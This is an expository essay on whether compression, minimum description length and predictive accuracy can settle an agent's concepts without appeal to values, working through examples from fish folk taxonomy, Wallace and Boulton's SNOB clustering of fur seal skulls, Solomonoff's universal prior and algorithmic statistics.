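# Can compression or predictive accuracy choose an agent's concepts without values?

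## What would it mean to choose concepts without values?

A concept is a category or variable that an agent uses to describe and predict things, such as "seal", "temperature" or "the bias of this coin". An agent's ontology is the whole set of concepts it uses for some domain. Philosophers disagree about whether the world determines which ontology is right or people choose their categories to suit their purposes. Information theory, the mathematics of codes and messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, suggests one way to choose an ontology. Regular data take fewer symbols to write down than irregular data, so perhaps the right concepts are those that let an agent record its observations most briefly, or predict them best. If so, choosing concepts would not require anyone's moral, political or practical aims.

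People can sort the same facts in different ways, as a study of anglers in north central Wisconsin shows. In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues gave 32 expert anglers cards naming 44 local kinds of fish and asked them to group those that "go together by nature". Half of the anglers were Menominee, a Native American people whose reservation lies in the area, and half were European-Americans living nearby. The European-Americans justified 62% of their groups by family or body form, 32% by human goals (game fish, baitfish, "garbage fish") and only 6% by ecology. The Menominee justified 40% by ecology, 33% by family or form and 27% by goals. The Menominee placed trout near other river fish, while the European-Americans placed them near other desirable game fish.

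When Medin and colleagues asked for a sort by shared habitat, they found no reliable difference between the Menominee and the European-American anglers. The European-American anglers also knew where fish live, but had organised their fish by something else. The two groups' piles were still much alike, and matched scientific taxonomy about equally well (correlations of 0.62 and 0.60), because fish have features that go together and both groups had noticed them.

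Professional biologists face the same choice. In *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, Ludwig (2015) imagines a zoo with Bengal and Sumatran tigers and asks how many species it holds. A biologist who defines species by interbreeding counts one, because the two kinds can produce fertile offspring of both sexes, but a biologist who defines a species as the smallest distinguishable cluster with a common line of descent counts two. Both definitions are reasonable. Ludwig points out that reproduction and ecological niche each pick out stable clusters of properties, and that these clusters only partly overlap.

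An agent cannot avoid choosing concepts by declining to sort things. Suppose it notes twenty yes-or-no features of every fish. That allows 1,048,576 combinations. If the agent treated each combination as a separate kind, it would meet most of them once or never, so it would have no past cases to base predictions on. It can use last year's fish to learn about today's only because it groups both as trout.

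### The value-free proposal

Zack Davis's essay *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) argues that predictive accuracy can determine which categories to use. Sailors once grouped dolphins with fish, which was good enough for their purposes. As people learned more about dolphins, grouping them with fish led to worse predictions than grouping them with monkeys, squirrels and horses. Davis proposes to call a category wrong to the extent that relying on it gives a worse "Bayes-score", which is based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. An imagined opponent in the essay replies that reality does not come with category boundaries already marked, and that questions about where to draw them are questions about values or priorities.

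Compression leads to a similar view. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald starts from the idea that any regularity in data can be used to shorten their description, so the more we can compress the data, the more we have learned about them. He compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly has no description much shorter than the string itself. The third has about four 0s for every 1 but no other pattern, and can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits. A learner who has found the pattern in the third string can both shorten its description and better predict the next digit.

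In its strongest form, the value-free proposal is to take the observations as given and score every ontology by a single criterion, such as total code length. An ontology's score is then the fewest bits needed to record those observations using its concepts. Under this proposal, the ontology with the lowest score is the right one. A trout fisherman and a conservation officer who start from the same observations will compute the same scores, no matter how differently they value fish.

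The proposal allows agents to have interests. In a follow-up essay, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Davis distinguishes caring about how well a model performs on particular real-world data from caring about some feature of the model itself. People with different values may care about different data, whereas someone who cares about a feature of the model might want dolphins classified as fish regardless of how that affects its predictions. The proposal can allow the first and rule out the second. An agent's aims can influence whether it observes the river or the lake, but not which concepts it chooses once it has its observations.

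### Code length, entropy and prediction

To compare ontologies in bits, one needs the link between bits and probabilities. *Condensation*, an essay on a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, has a convenient illustration: Alice keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder and wants to spend as little ink on it as she can. She should give common visitors short codes and rare visitors long ones. Suppose the visitors and their probabilities are these:

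| Visitor | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| starling | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| sparrow | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| finch | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| woodpecker | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

An outcome of probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, so a finch, with probability 1/8, gets 3 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Alice can run the entries together without commas and still read them back. The average length per visit is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. This average is the entropy of the source, and Shannon proved that no code can have a lower average in the long run. If Alice wrongly believed all four birds were equally common, she would use two bits for each, which is an average of a quarter of a bit more per visit, or 250 bits over a thousand visits.

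A code can also be read as a set of probabilities. Short codewords are scarce because there are only two binary strings of length 1 and four of length 2, just as high probabilities are scarce because probabilities must sum to one. Grünwald makes this exact by reading a codeword of n bits as a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. For any code of the kind Alice uses, these probabilities never sum to more than one. They show what she is betting on when she chooses the code, though she need not believe that they are the true frequencies.

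Log loss measures predictive accuracy as −log₂ of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Say Alice forecasts each bird before it lands, and she gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 to the next three birds that land. Her log loss is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. She gave the whole sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16, and an outcome of probability 1/16 takes 4 bits to record. The two totals always agree because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

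Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the standard procedure for turning such forecasts into a file. Arithmetic coding divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible birds in proportion to their forecast probabilities. It keeps the stretch for the bird that came, then divides that stretch in the same way for each later bird. After Alice's three birds the stretch has length 1/16, and specifying a point inside it takes the ideal four bits plus a small overhead. Any compression program can also be used to produce forecasts. If adding "starling" to the diary lengthens the compressed file by one bit and adding "finch" lengthens it by three, the program in effect gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8.

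This is why compressing well and predicting well under log loss are the same task. The equivalence holds for log loss in particular. A loss function is any rule that assigns a penalty to each kind of prediction error, and one that doubled the penalty for failing to predict a woodpecker might rank two forecasters differently than log loss does.

The equivalence also covers only the length of the compressed data, not the length of the predictor's description. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. The standard compression program gzip reached 32.3%. When they counted the model as part of the compressed file, Llama 2's figure rose to 1,408.9%, while gzip's did not change. Which of the two compresses better therefore depends on whether the model's size is counted.

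In this arithmetic, concepts are latent variables, quantities that are not in the data but that someone posits to explain how the data are related. *Condensation* gives the example of a coin's bias, which nobody observes directly but which explains what many flips have in common. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads nine times in ten or one that lands heads one time in ten, and ten flips give nine heads and a tail. An agent without the concept of bias treats each flip as fifty-fifty and needs 10 bits to record the flips. An agent with the concept uses 1 bit to say that the coin favours heads, about 0.15 bits for each head and 3.3 for the tail, or about 5.7 bits in total. If the flips had come out five and five, the agent with the concept would have needed more than 18 bits and would have done better without it. On the value-free proposal, an agent chooses its ontology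 by making this kind of comparison on a larger scale.

### What has to go in before an answer comes out

A preference for accurate predictions or short descriptions is itself a standard, so "value-free" cannot mean free of every standard. Philosophers of science therefore distinguish epistemic values, which concern truth and knowledge, from non-epistemic ones, which are moral, political, practical or personal. Steel (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk*, counts a value as epistemic if it promotes the attainment of truths, either in itself or as a means. Accuracy meets this test. Simplicity is usually counted as epistemic too, but it must be shown to help us reach truths, because a simple theory can be false. Some philosophers doubt that the two kinds of value can be cleanly separated. Ludwig grants the distinction for the sake of argument, but holds that choices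 among ontologies often depend on non-epistemic values anyway. Concepts can be chosen without values, in this sense, only if the distinction holds and epistemic values are sufficient to make the choice.

A fair test of whether a criterion can choose concepts without values is to ask what someone must supply before it gives an answer. Shannon's theory requires a probability distribution. Algorithmic information theory measures a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that this measure doesn't require a distribution. But it does require a choice of programming language, and so does the universal prior, which weights data by the programs that produce them.

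Each such input may be fixed by the evidence, arbitrary, or a reflection of somebody's aims. Alice can find the frequency of starlings at the feeder by counting, but the record of her counts can't justify her code as a whole. Grünwald notes that once the data are in, one can always devise a code that writes the entire record as a single "1", so a short description means something only if the code was chosen beforehand. The justification for the code therefore has to come from earlier evidence or from something other than evidence.

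"Arbitrary" and "value-laden" are different objections, and critics of the proposal weaken their case when they conflate them. Alice could swap the codewords for finch and woodpecker, which would be arbitrary but harmless because every length stays the same. Arbitrary choices can also do harm, because with small samples, Grünwald warns, the hypothesis with the shortest description may depend on details of a programming language's syntax. That is a defect in the method, but it need not reflect anyone's interests. The category "garbage fish" does reflect what anglers want, but it isn't arbitrary, since anglers who want the same things from a river will largely agree on what belongs in it.

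Arbitrary inputs and inputs that reflect aims also need different remedies. An arbitrary input can be dealt with by adopting a convention or by proving that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Neither would help with an input that reflects aims, because it would still be unclear whose aims they are and why others should accept them. An arbitrary input can also come to reflect aims if someone chooses a syntax because they know it favours the conclusion they prefer.

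The proposal is weakest at three points. First, program length depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure it, and the observations do not determine which machine to use. Second, two different ontologies may give the same probabilities to every possible observation (a predictive tie), and then accuracy cannot distinguish between them. Third, the proposal takes the observations as given, but somebody has to decide which ones to collect, and *Condensation* notes that dividing them into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

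## How does minimum description length choose categories?

Minimum description length (MDL) picks the hypothesis that takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the hypothesis and the data described with its help. When the hypothesis is a set of categories, a new category has to save more bits in describing things than its own description takes. Counting the hypothesis can change the result. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia very well only if they left the size of the model out of the total.

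In *An information measure for classification* (1968), Wallace and Boulton suggested that the best way to sort things, such as animal specimens, into classes is the one that allows the briefest record of all their measurements. This was ten years before the method got its present name. Existing methods grouped things by similarity, but there were many measures of similarity, they led to quite different classifications, and the user usually had to pick whichever gave the most useful result. Wallace and Boulton wanted a score that would apply to any classification, however somebody had arrived at it. They too began with usefulness, describing the members of a good class as things we can usefully treat as equivalent "in some discussion". But their score is calculated only from the measurements and does not depend on what the discussion is about.

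### A classification as a message

Imagine a sender who has the table and a receiver who does not. The receiver knows how many things there are, how many attributes each has, and what sort of attribute each one is (a length, say, or a colour). The sender's message has five parts:

1. the number of classes;
2. a dictionary of class names, with short names for common classes, like the codewords in Alice's bird diary;
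3. a description of each class, which gives the distribution of every attribute among its members;
4. for each thing, the name of its class;
5. for each thing, its attribute values, in a code suited to its class.

Stating the number of classes hardly affects the comparison, because Wallace and Boulton treat every number from 1 to 100 as equally likely, so each takes the same message length to state. Classes save space by shortening the encoding of attribute values. If most skulls in a class are close to the class average in length, the sender can use short codewords for lengths near the average and long ones only for the few skulls far from it. In return, the sender has to include the dictionary, the class descriptions and the labels, which lengthen the message.

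Class descriptions can be approximate. Wallace and Boulton show that, for a measurement that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in a class of n members, the total description is shortest when the class average is stated in steps of σ√(12/n). For a class of 60, that is nearly half a standard deviation, and finer steps would add more bits to the average than they saved in describing the members. A class four times as large calls for steps half as wide, which take one more bit. The number of bits needed for each parameter (a number that describes a class) therefore grows as half the logarithm of the class's size, and a common rule of thumb is to count ½ log₂ n bits per parameter.

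### A hundred animals

Suppose the table lists a hundred animals with ten yes/no attributes each. Each attribute is "yes" with probability 0.9 for half of the animals and 0.1 for the other half. The table doesn't show which animals belong to which half.

If the sender uses no classes, each of the 1,000 answers takes one bit, because "yes" and "no" are equally common for every attribute. The sender must also state ten frequencies, which take ½ log₂ 100, or about 3.3, bits each. The total is about 1,030 bits.

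With two classes, every animal needs a one-bit label. Once the receiver knows the class, the likely answer takes 0.15 bits and the unlikely one 3.3, for an average of 0.469 bits per answer. The message must now include twenty frequencies, but each describes only fifty animals and takes about 2.8 bits. With a few more bits for the proportions of the classes, the total is about 630 bits, so using two categories saves about 400.

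Going from two classes to three would make the message longer. For example, the sender might divide the mostly-yes class by its first attribute, into 45 animals with "yes" and 5 with "no". That attribute then needs no further bits for these fifty animals, which saves 23 bits, but their labels take 23 bits more because they now carry the same information. The other nine attributes are no easier to predict than before, because attributes within a class are independent in this example. Describing the extra class therefore makes the message about 14 bits longer overall.

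| Bits for | No classes | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 100 | 123 |
| Attribute values | 1,000 | 469 | 446 |
| Attribute frequencies | 33 | 56 | 67 |
| Class proportions | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,030 | 630 | 640 |

If every animal had its own class, the class descriptions would repeat the original table, and the labels would add to its length. Wallace and Boulton point out that a score counting only the labels and attribute values would keep improving as classes were added, since extra classes can always fit chance patterns in a sample. Counting the class descriptions too gives the total a minimum, so the calculation determines the number of classes and the user does not have to set a stopping rule.

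The best set of classes changes as data accumulate. The bits saved by a division grow in proportion to the number of animals, but the bits needed to describe the classes grow only logarithmically, so fainter distinctions begin to shorten the total description. The 1968 scheme could miss some of these distinctions however many animals there were. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, for example, sorting each animal by the majority of its answers would save about 0.63 bits per animal on the answers, but each label would take a whole bit, so the division would never shorten the description.

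Wallace and Dowe (2000), in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions*, describe the fix. An animal that fits two classes equally well can go into either, so the sender can let the next bit of the message decide which label to use. The label then also conveys that bit, which effectively makes it one bit shorter. This code lets the two faint classes save about 0.04 bits per animal, so with about 1,030 animals the total saving covers the bits needed to describe them. Wallace and Dowe also note that the all-or-nothing labels had exaggerated the distance between overlapping classes and understated the spread within each.

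### The fur seal skulls

Wallace and Boulton wrote a program called SNOB that searches for the classification with the shortest message. In 1968 they had only one set of data with an established classification to test it on: some 30 measurements of each of 217 fur seal skulls, which Judith King of the British Museum had supplied. Zoologists had assigned the skulls to six kinds of seal. SNOB had no information about the sex of the animals or where people had caught them. It produced seven classes, and the published results show where 213 of the skulls went:

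| Class | Skulls | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 28 Australian and 9 Cape males |
| 2 | 18 | 17 Antarctic females and 1 Subantarctic female |
| 3 | 36 | 23 South American, 6 Australian, 4 Cape and 3 New Zealand males |
| 4 | 26 | 12 New Zealand, 7 South American and 7 Subantarctic males |
| 5 | 19 | 10 Australian, 5 Cape, 2 South American, 1 Antarctic and 1 New Zealand females |
| 6 | 61 | 59 Antarctic males, 1 South American and 1 Subantarctic male |
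| 7 | 16 | 8 Subantarctic females, 7 Subantarctic males and 1 New Zealand female |

If we name each class after its most common kind of seal, 164 of the 213 skulls (77%) fall under the right name. SNOB did best on the Antarctic fur seal, putting 76 of its 77 skulls in two classes that contain almost nothing else. Where SNOB departed from the zoologists, the reason was usually that the skulls were similar. It could not separate Australian from Cape fur seals, whose average measurements within each sex seldom differ by more than about 0.3 standard deviations. Wallace and Boulton also found it hard to see any difference by eye. The seven Subantarctic males in class 7 were the younger ones, whose skulls look more like those of females.

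Taxonomists have since moved closer to SNOB's classification on two points. The 1968 labels made the Cape and Australian seals separate species, and the Antarctic and Subantarctic seals subspecies of one species. The Society for Marine Mammalogy's *List of Marine Mammal Species and Subspecies* (2024) makes the first pair subspecies of one species and the second pair separate species. This gives the method some support, but less than it appears to. *Genetic Variation of Southern Hemisphere Fur Seals* (Lento, Haddon and colleagues, 1997) reports that taxonomists ranked the Cape and Australian seals as subspecies because of where they live and minor differences between their skulls, so they were partly using the same evidence as SNOB. They separated the Antarctic and Subantarctic seals by pup coat colour and weaning age, which were not in SNOB's table. Lento and colleagues also compared one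 gene in four Antarctic and four Subantarctic seals, all from an island where both breed, and it did not separate them.

SNOB's classes also follow sex as much as species. It puts male and female Antarctic fur seals in different classes, although zoologists count them as one kind of animal. The split follows correctly from the calculation, because male and female skulls differ enough that separate descriptions shorten the message. Zoologists group the sexes together because they breed with each other, and the table had no column for breeding. Wallace and Boulton mention that a message could also describe classes of classes, which would allow "Antarctic fur seal" to appear as a heading over its two sexes, but only if the heading shortened the record of the skulls.

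### From two-part codes to luckiness functions

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the name "minimum description length" in 1978, along with a general analysis of two-part codes. A two-part code first describes a hypothesis H and then uses it to describe the data D, taking L(H) + L(D|H) bits in total. SNOB's message has this form, with the classes and labels as the hypothesis. The second term is the log loss of the hypothesis on the data. The first term depends on the code for hypotheses, and Grünwald warns that this can make the procedure arbitrary.

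Normalised maximum likelihood doesn't require choosing a code for the parameters. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) calls it perhaps the most fundamental code in MDL. The method starts with a family of distributions, such as all possible frequencies of "yes". For every data set that could have occurred, it takes the highest probability that any member of the family gives to that data set. These probabilities add up to more than one, so it divides each by their sum.

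One yes/no attribute of two animals is enough to show the calculation. If both answers are "yes", the best-fitting frequency is 1, which gives the data probability 1. Two "no" answers also get probability 1. For "yes, no" and "no, yes", the best frequency is ½, which gives each record probability ¼. These four values sum to 2.5, and dividing each by that sum gives the records probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Every record therefore takes log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, more bits than it would if the best frequency were known in advance. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess. Grünwald and Roos call this excess the complexity of the family, and it grows with the number of different data sets the family can fit well. For a hundred animals it is about 3.7 bits per attribute, close to the 3.3 that the rule of thumb gives.

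So far the user has chosen only the family. But the sum is infinite for most families whose data have no upper limit, including bell curves with an unknown average, so the method gives no answer for data like the seal skulls. One solution is to allow only averages within some range, but Grünwald and Roos object that it is unclear where to put the boundaries. Wallace and Boulton had also needed a range, and took theirs from the spread of the whole sample.

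Grünwald and Roos prefer a luckiness function, which gives a weight to each parameter value. For each data set, one multiplies the probability under each parameter value by that value's weight, takes the largest product, and divides it by the sum of the largest products over all data sets, as before. If the data favour heavily weighted values, the user is lucky and gets good results from a small sample; otherwise, the user needs more data.

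A luckiness function resembles the prior probabilities of Bayesian statistics, but it need not express a belief. Someone may favour hypotheses with few relevant attributes because they hope these will predict reasonably well for now, even if they are almost certain that a more complicated hypothesis will eventually prove better. Grünwald and Roos accept that the user may choose the function for purely pragmatic reasons and that it often contains a subjective element. By default, they recommend equal weights where the sum is finite, and otherwise weights calculated from the first few observations.

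The luckiness function lets an agent's aims influence its choice of concepts, but for well-behaved families it affects only a constant in the code length. The rest is the code length of the best fit in hindsight plus ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter. Suppose a user dislikes extra classes and adds ten bits to the code length for a second one. In the original example, where two classes give a code about 400 bits shorter, this makes no difference. With the faint classes, MDL adds the second class after about 1,300 animals instead of about 1,030. Two agents that had seen 1,100 animals could therefore have different ontologies because they hoped for different things, but they would agree after 2,000.

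### What more data can correct

SNOB also depends on inputs that no luckiness function covers: the list of attributes, the precision of the measurements, the assumed shape of a class, and the assumption that attributes are independent within a class.

The precision of the measurements usually doesn't affect which classification gives the shortest description. Recording the skulls to a tenth of a millimetre instead of a whole one would add about 3.3 bits per measurement, or some 21,600 bits for the whole table, but as Wallace and Dowe explain, it would add the same amount under every classification. Precision does matter if the ruler is so coarse that different skulls give the same reading, and measuring more skulls with that ruler will not recover the difference.

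Measuring more skulls does not improve the list of attributes either, because each skull adds a row to the table, not a column. If nobody recorded which seals breed together, SNOB cannot use that information. A different list of attributes might have produced different classes.

More data can make SNOB's categories worse if it assumes the wrong shape for a class. SNOB describes each measurement in a class by a bell curve, but real classes may be lopsided. Several overlapping bell curves then fit a single class better than one does, as an example in *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) shows. Adding those curves shortens the total description only when the sample is large enough, and SNOB would then report each curve as a separate class.

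Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove a result of this kind for Bayesian methods. If the assumed shape of the classes is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the probability of any particular number of classes goes to zero as data accumulate, because ever larger numbers fit better. The number of cell classes they inferred from mouse-brain gene-expression data kept rising as they used more of the data. The theorem is about Bayesian inference, not MDL, but Wallace and Dowe equate a hypothesis's message length with the logarithm of its posterior probability, so SNOB should behave similarly. Setting a maximum doesn't solve the problem, because Cai and colleagues find that the probability then typically settles on the maximum, which for Wallace and Boulton would have been 100 classes.

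The independence assumption can have the same effect. Large seals tend to have longer and wider skulls. SNOB cannot represent this correlation within a class, but it can divide the seals into small, medium and large ones, and with enough skulls the division will save bits. Wallace and Boulton knew that the assumption was a simplification and hoped to remove it. Wallace and Dowe report later extensions that allow for some correlations.

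*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) conjectures from its simulations that assuming the wrong cluster shape mostly splits true clusters, so the surplus classes cause only moderate errors in interpretation. If so, the important boundaries survive and an analyst can merge the pieces afterwards, but would need a reason other than code length, since merging makes the code longer. The conjecture also assumes that there are true clusters. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) contrasts recordings from several neurons, which have a true number of sources, with collections of documents or images, where the clusters may be purely notional. Finding twelve clusters in recordings from five neurons is a mistake, but it is much less clear what would make twelve clusters of documents a mistake.

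A better remedy is to give the method more shapes to choose from. Wallace and Dowe describe word counts from seventeenth-century texts, which SNOB could model with either a bell curve or the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The bell curve gave the shorter message, so the data determined that choice. Somebody still has to decide which shapes to offer. Wallace and Boulton tried to make theirs as "colourless" as possible, though they thought the theory of evolution might suggest a better one for species. Grünwald also recommends using what one knows about the subject. The alternative is to allow every distribution a computer can calculate and measure each by the length of its program on a universal computer.

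## Does a universal prior pick out concepts at all?

SNOB could describe seals only with the class shapes that Wallace and Boulton had given it. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Its reference machine is a universal computer whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. As with Alice's codewords, no program is the beginning of another. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops.

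For data x, the universal prior adds up 2⁻ⁿ for every program whose output begins with x, not only the shortest, where n is the program's length in bits. The sum is the probability that the machine's output would begin with x if fair coin tosses supplied the bits of its program. The weights cannot add up to more than one, because the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with a given n-bit program fill an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, and the intervals of different programs do not overlap (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*).

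The forecast for the next digit depends on the weights of the programs that have been right so far. Suppose only three remain, one of 10 bits and two of 12 bits. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of each 12-bit program. If it and one of the 12-bit programs print 0 next, while the other prints 1, the probability of 0 is 5/6. If the next digit is 0, the program that printed 1 is eliminated.

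### What the guarantee covers

The case for this method rests on a short proof, which *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) sets out. The universal prior can be written as a weighted average over a pool of predictors that includes every computable one. If a predictor has weight w, the average gives any data at least w times the probability that the predictor gives them, a property called dominance. Taking logarithms shows that the universal prior's total log loss can exceed the predictor's by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the data.

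Suppose someone has an excellent program for forecasting the birds at Alice's feeder, and its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The universal prior will lose at most 1,000 bits more than that program in total, which over a million visits is at most a thousandth of a bit per visit. This bound holds for every possible sequence of birds. It means little for short records, because on fewer than 1,000 binary digits, guessing fifty-fifty every time would also stay within 1,000 bits of the best predictor.

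No computer can calculate these forecasts exactly. Sterkenburg adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most ½. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit of this sequence, while a predictor built for the sequence would lose nothing. Anyone who uses the universal prior in practice must therefore use an approximation, which lacks the guarantee.

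The proof of the guarantee works for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs, which is a more awkward problem for the value-free proposal. Sterkenburg also points out that feeding the machines the tosses of a loaded coin gives the same family of priors, even though a program's weight then depends on how many 1s it contains as well as on its length. He concludes that the forecasts are good because of dominance, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds.

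A universal prior gives short programs large weights, so the allowance of extra loss is small whenever a simple predictor does well. But no prior can give large weights to all of infinitely many predictors, and any set of weights can be read as code lengths in which the heavily weighted predictors are short. "Simple" then means little more than "heavily weighted", unless there are independent grounds for choosing the reference machine. The guarantee does not show that short descriptions identify the right concepts, since a prior can have it without identifying any concepts.

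### Forecasts without categories

Some advocates of Solomonoff's method do not regard its lack of concepts as a defect. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that concept learning can be recast as sequence prediction. They add that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. They might therefore say that an agent able to forecast everything it will observe does not also need an ontology.

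Recasting the problem this way works best when somebody has already chosen the concepts. Given the measurements of many skulls, each followed by a zoologist's label, the universal prior would learn to forecast the next skull's label. Given a table without labels, from which SNOB had to produce classes, the universal prior forecasts the next measurement but produces no classes. Its forecast is an average over many programs. One might sort the seals by species, another by sex, and a third might not sort them at all, and averaging over them doesn't require choosing one.

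One could discard the average and look inside the shortest program that prints the data. According to *Condensation*, this program could be an "incomprehensible mess" rather than the beautiful scientific theory many people imagine. The definition of K(x) doesn't reward keeping separate matters separate. If a program could save three bits by using the same code for jaw length and for the order in which the museum numbered its skulls, the shortest program would do so. Eisenstat's theory of condensation is an attempt to remedy this by also requiring that the code be easy to consult. An older approach keeps the shortest description and tries to divide it into meaningful and accidental parts.

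### Separating structure from noise

Andrei Kolmogorov suggested this division in talks in the 1970s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, illustrate it with a record of the positions of the planets. One part of the description would contain the law of gravity and the settings for these observations, and the other would contain the measurement errors. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in *Algorithmic Statistics*, developed the idea into a theory in which a model is a finite set S of strings that includes the data. Describing the data x takes K(S) bits to specify the set and log₂|S| bits to identify x within it, where |S| is the number of members.

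The 10,000-digit string with four 0s for every 1 shows how this works. Suppose it records the flips of a biased coin, that exactly 2,000 of the digits are 1s, 200 of them among the first 1,000 digits, and that it has no other pattern. If the reader of the description knows the length of the record, these are some of the possible models:

| Set of strings | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
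|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 digits | about 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Those with exactly 2,000 ones | 13 | 7,213 | 7,226 |
| Those that also share the record's first 1,000 digits | 735 | 6,491 | 7,226 |
| The record alone | 7,226 | 0 | 7,226 |

The set of all strings is too large because it doesn't reflect how rare 1s are. Each of the other three sets gives a description as short as the shortest program, so total code length cannot distinguish the set that captures the coin's bias from the set that contains only the record. Grünwald and Vitányi acknowledge that an ideal version of MDL could pick any of the three.

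The theory breaks the tie by choosing the set with the shortest description among those that reach the shortest total. This set is called the minimal sufficient statistic. For the coin, it is the set of strings with exactly 2,000 ones, so the model part is 13 bits that encode how often the coin landed on 1, and the order of the flips counts as noise. This is roughly the concept of bias, and nobody had to supply a list of distributions beforehand. If the 2,000 ones had all come first, this set would no longer reach the shortest total, because a very short program could print the whole record.

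Kolmogorov's structure function shows the trade-off for a given string. For each limit on the model's size in bits, it gives the fewest bits of noise that a model within that limit can leave. For the coin, it falls steeply to 7,213 bits by the time the limit reaches 13 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model removes only one bit of noise, because the extra bits only record individual flips. The minimal sufficient statistic is the model at the point where the steep fall ends.

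### Halting programs and old recordings

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi proved that for some strings, the minimal sufficient statistic is essentially the string alone, so all of the string's information counts as structure. But Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) show in their survey, *Algorithmic statistics*, that a random process has a negligible chance of producing a string without a simple, well-fitting model.

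They consider another result much more damaging. Suppose someone digitises a very old, dusty and scratched recording. The model part should describe the music and the general character of the noise, and the other part should describe the individual crackles. Finding the minimal sufficient statistic would then mean restoring the recording.

To see why it may not, we can imagine running every program of up to m bits in parallel, listing the outputs as they appear, and cutting the list into blocks whose sizes are powers of two. One block contains the digitised recording and, being a set, can serve as a model of it. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that for any model of the recording, one can choose m so that the block is about as good. Apart from small terms, neither the block's description nor the total description length it gives is longer than the original model's. But the information needed to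 find the block concerns its place in the list, which depends on which programs eventually halt and has nothing in particular to do with music. Two quite different recordings could have the same minimal sufficient statistic.

Looking for a more natural set of the same size does not help. Where the structure function falls steeply just before the corner, a short program can turn any minimal sufficient statistic into any other, so they all contain almost the same information. The theorem ignores differences about as small as the logarithm of the data's length, so it does not undermine the coin example, whose whole model takes 13 bits. It applies to highly structured data, where concepts would be most useful.

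Vereshchagin and Shen describe a repair that accepts a set as a model only if a short program can compute it from the data and also halts on every other input. They prove that this roughly amounts to requiring the set to be one cell of a simple partition, a rule that sorts all possible strings into non-overlapping groups. Such a set is much closer to an ordinary category. "Trout" applies to fish that nobody has caught yet, whereas a block in the list of outputs may be easy to identify only for someone who knows which programs halt.

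The repair doesn't work for every string. Some strings have a good model of the restricted kind, and every block of about the same size fails the test, as hoped. But for other, "strange" strings, requiring a proper category rules out the shortest description. An unrestricted model can describe a strange string of n digits with n/3 bits of structure and n/3 bits of noise, while a restricted model needs about n/3 more bits for at least one of the two parts.

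### Can anyone measure the amount of structure?

A more modest aim would be to measure how much structure data contain without identifying that structure. The sophistication of a string is the number of bits in the model part of its description, though researchers have defined it in several ways. In *Two problems for sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue that many of these definitions are unsound and that an objective measure may be impossible.

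Kolmogorov complexity is fixed only up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. The definitions therefore admit every two-part description whose total length is within a fixed number of bits of the shortest, and then pick the one with the smallest model. Changing the machine alters each model's length by a limited amount, but this can be enough to move descriptions into or out of the admitted group, and the smallest model in the new group may be far larger or smaller than before.

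*The problem of Sophistication*, a set of slides by the three researchers on the same work, shows that this can fail in two ways. A universal computer can itself serve as a model, with the shortest program for the data as the "noise". This model is tiny and fits any data. The usual response is to allow only models that halt on every input, but a universal computer with a time limit meets that requirement, and the limit can be so large that it hardly ever matters. On some reference machines, this time-limited model is always chosen for ordinary data, so the faces and plot twists in a television broadcast count as noise. On other machines, a model that contains only the data beats every alternative by more than the slack, so everything counts as structure.

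These machines are contrived, but excluding them for that reason would require a criterion for telling contrived machines from natural ones, and the definition of sophistication doesn't contain one. Bloem and colleagues argue that the whole project is a lost cause, but they describe the argument as informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

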